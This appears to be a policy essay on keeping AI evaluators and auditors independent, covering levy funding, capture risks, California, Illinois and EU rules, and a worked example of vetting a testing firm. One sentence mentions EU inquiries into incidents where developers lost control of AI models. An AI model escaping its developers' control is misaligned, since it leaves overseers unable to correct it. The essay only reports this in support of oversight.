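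The pooled funding proposed in Tech Policy Press would make an evaluator's income depend less on any one developer's approval. In a strong version, a law would make every large developer pay a levy, and a board would use the money to hire evaluators. If the levy raised $60 million a year in proportion to revenue, a developer with a quarter of the industry's revenue would pay $15 million no matter how harshly the evaluators criticised it.

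American accounting has a similar system. Under a 2002 law, listed companies pay a compulsory fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of accounting firms. The inspectors therefore don't need those firms' goodwill to get paid, but the fee did not protect the board from employees who wanted jobs at the firms. From 2015, current and former board employees gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some had moved to KPMG, and another hoped to. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and over cheating in its internal exams.

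The main objection to a fund is that the industry could capture its board. Developers would have a strong reason to seek seats, and so would evaluators that wanted the money. A captured board could do more damage than a captured evaluator, because it could cut off funding to every critic at once.

The law could reduce this danger by fixing the levy, keeping anyone who pays into the fund or receives money from it off the board, giving members a single long term, and requiring the board to publish each application it refuses. A government could still appoint people who sympathise with the industry, so dividing the board's power would also help. The board would keep a list of qualified evaluators, and a lottery would assign them to developers, much as researchers assigned auditors at random in Gujarat. The board could then drop a critical evaluator only by openly removing it from the list, and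 the evaluator could appeal.

Companies that like choosing their own assessors will oppose such a lottery. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the system.

A public evaluator with a legal right of inspection would need neither clients nor a developer's permission. But it would be exposed to political pressure, as the unpublished research at CAISSI suggests. A legislature could require the agency to publish its findings within, say, 90 days and to explain any delay to a committee in writing.

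### What the new laws require

Three American state laws and the rules for the EU's scientific panel use some of these safeguards.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the rules | IVOs that the state designates | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Auditors of large developers | Up to 60 experts |
| Money | Market-rate fees, never tied to the result | No interest likely to impair independence, apart from a reasonable fee | No financial interest in either direction; fees never tied to the result | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence |
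| Past jobs | Left to the agency | 12 months, for people who had a major role in what they would audit | No waiting period | No fixed period |
| Future jobs | Left to the agency | No job talks during the audit | No rule | No provider job during the two-year term |
| Checking one's own work | Left to the agency | Forbidden | No specific rule | The Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks |
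| Left for later | Most of the criteria for IVOs | Any further professional standards | The meaning of "generally accepted auditing standards" | Detailed procedures, including for votes |

California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules for individuals, but they apply only to "covered AI audits", which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out one of these audits without registering. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would usually fall outside the definition unless a state law called for it.

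Licensed accountants automatically meet AB 1405's independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules. The state agency also passes complaints about them to the Board of Accountancy instead of investigating them itself. Accountants have long experience with financial conflicts, but their rules were not written with AI models in mind. The exemption also gives large accounting firms an advantage over specialist evaluators, which must learn a new set of rules.

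Registration could be expensive for auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could keep small non-profits out. The law caps fees at the cost of running the scheme but allows lower ones, so the agency could base fees on each auditor's income.

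SB 813 leaves the criteria for designating and suspending independent verification organizations (IVOs) to the Government Operations Agency, which must write them by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. According to the text on CalMatters, IVOs must also report changes in their funding each year.

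Working groups will advise the agency on the criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not limit either group's share of the seats or require members to disclose their interests. An earlier version gave the job to a seven-member commission. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, AI businesses would have had two of the seats. The others would have gone to an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the Board of Accountancy and the attorney general.

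The enacted version could still work well if the agency has staff who can judge what the engineers tell it, because the groups only advise and the agency decides. The agency should publish the members' employers and clients with each draft. It could also copy AB 1405's rules on past jobs and self-review into the IVO criteria, since the first IVOs may start work before the register opens in 2029.

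Illinois will require independent audits of the largest AI developers, which California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, annual audits starting in 2028 will check whether developers have followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The audits apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing would not be audited.

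The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire while holding Goodfire shares. But the Act would not stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. An individual auditor's conflicts only have to appear in the report, even if that auditor left the developer a week earlier.

Under the Illinois Act, auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, unlike evaluators in voluntary schemes. But a developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, so an auditor may struggle to defend a disputed finding later. The developer publishes the report within 30 days and can redact both the published version and the state's copy. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

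The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", but it does not name anyone to define those terms for AI. Evaluators and accountants will probably define them in their own documents, including AEF-1. Illinois may therefore end up relying on a standard that the auditors wrote and the state never decided to adopt. The state could avoid this by publishing its own guidance before 2028.

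The EU's scientific panel needs at least 31 votes to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model when all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to publish declarations of interest that include relevant facts about close family. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) started the ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers on the day an expert applied.

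An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the final version requires only independence from model providers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to managing conflicts instead of excluding them. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that these companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. The legal risk justifies caution, but a ban on every indirect tie would probably exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

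The European Commission says most members of its AI Act scientific panel work in academia. The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, and Miles Brundage of AVERI. The regulation bars an expert from having a contract with a developer, but it does not specify what happens when the expert's company has one. Apollo now works inside OpenAI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The Commission can exclude members with conflicts of interest from such tasks, and it should publish who took part.

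The AI Office is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations commented on its proposal in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says they suggested criteria for financial and managerial independence. The office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating models, so some were probably discussing how they themselves would be scored. The office kept control of the text and published its answers, which is a sound way to use experts with a stake in the outcome.

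However, a very strict score could lead to outsiders testing fewer models. If few evaluators qualified, more developers could use the code of practice's exception for those that fail to find a qualified evaluator.

The EU gives interested parties a separate place to speak. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum has elected one co-chair for commercial and one for non-commercial views. The scientific panel can also hold hearings with companies and other groups, and must publish who attended and what it concluded.

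**Congress.** Under the Illinois Act, a developer may follow a federal law instead if the state finds it at least as strict, including on independent audits. No such federal law exists yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. As Transformer describes them, the bills would regulate developers but would not license private evaluators. If Congress wants private firms to do some of the testing, it will need to add rules on which firms qualify and how they can lose that status.

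### A seat and a contract for the invented firm

Suppose the invented testing firm asks a state agency for a seat on the group drafting the standard. The firm could gain $2.5 million a year from the narrow wording of one clause. It also wants a contract to run the finished test on ten AI agents the state uses, at $250,000 per agent.

| Decision on the seat | What the agency gains | Expertise it loses | Conflict that remains |
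|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the firm | Help with every clause | Competitors may keep their methods secret from a rival | The firm can favour itself in many small choices of wording |
| Hear it as a witness | Its data, its account of how tests fail and comments on each draft | Its help while the group is choosing exact words | The firm can still argue for the narrow wording, but in public |
| Exclude it | Competitors speak more freely | All its data and its experience of an attack that only three firms know well | None through the drafting group |

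The agency should hear the firm as a witness rather than exclude it. The other two firms that know this attack would gain just as much from the narrow wording, so consistency would require excluding all three, and the agency would lose everything they know about the attack. It can question all three in front of the nine firms that the narrow wording would shut out, and have someone with no stake in the market write the clause. To recover some of the lost drafting help, it can have all twelve firms try out each draft.

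The firm may also bid for the contract, provided the agency publishes the final standard before it invites bids. If four of the ten agents use models from the firm's two main customers, another company should test those four. The agency will lose the firm's detailed knowledge of these models, but the firm's results on them would be the hardest to trust. The firm could still bid to test the other six, under a contract worth up to $1.5 million.

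A second tester should then repeat two of the six tests, chosen at random, for another $500,000. If the firm had misreported one result, the second tester would have a one-in-three chance of repeating that test, since 5 of the 15 possible pairs include it. If the firm had misreported three, the chance of repeating at least one of those tests would be 80%, or 12 of the 15 pairs. The checks would therefore be more likely to catch repeated misreporting than a single false result, but they would catch either only if the second tester is good enough to notice.

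The answer on the firm's seat would change if only the firm knew how to write the test. The agency could let the firm draft the technical part and have an independent expert review each version. In return, the firm would have to stay out of the first testing contract and teach other companies to run the test.

### Review the arrangement after a year

1. Compare the firm's owners, customers and donors with those it disclosed at the start. Did it report each change before somebody else found it?
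2. List everyone who has moved between the firm, the agency and the developers, with dates.
3. Count the recusals, and check in the minutes whether those members had already helped write the text.
4. Compare the firm's requests with the final wording, including the requests that failed.
5. Count the companies that can now supply the test. If there is still only one, find out what is keeping the others out.
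6. Repeat a random sample of the firm's results, and compare its findings on customers with its findings on other companies.
7. List the reports that are finished but unpublished, and who is holding each one back.
8. Work out what the agency could still do if the firm left tomorrow, then publish a decision to renew, change or end the arrangement.
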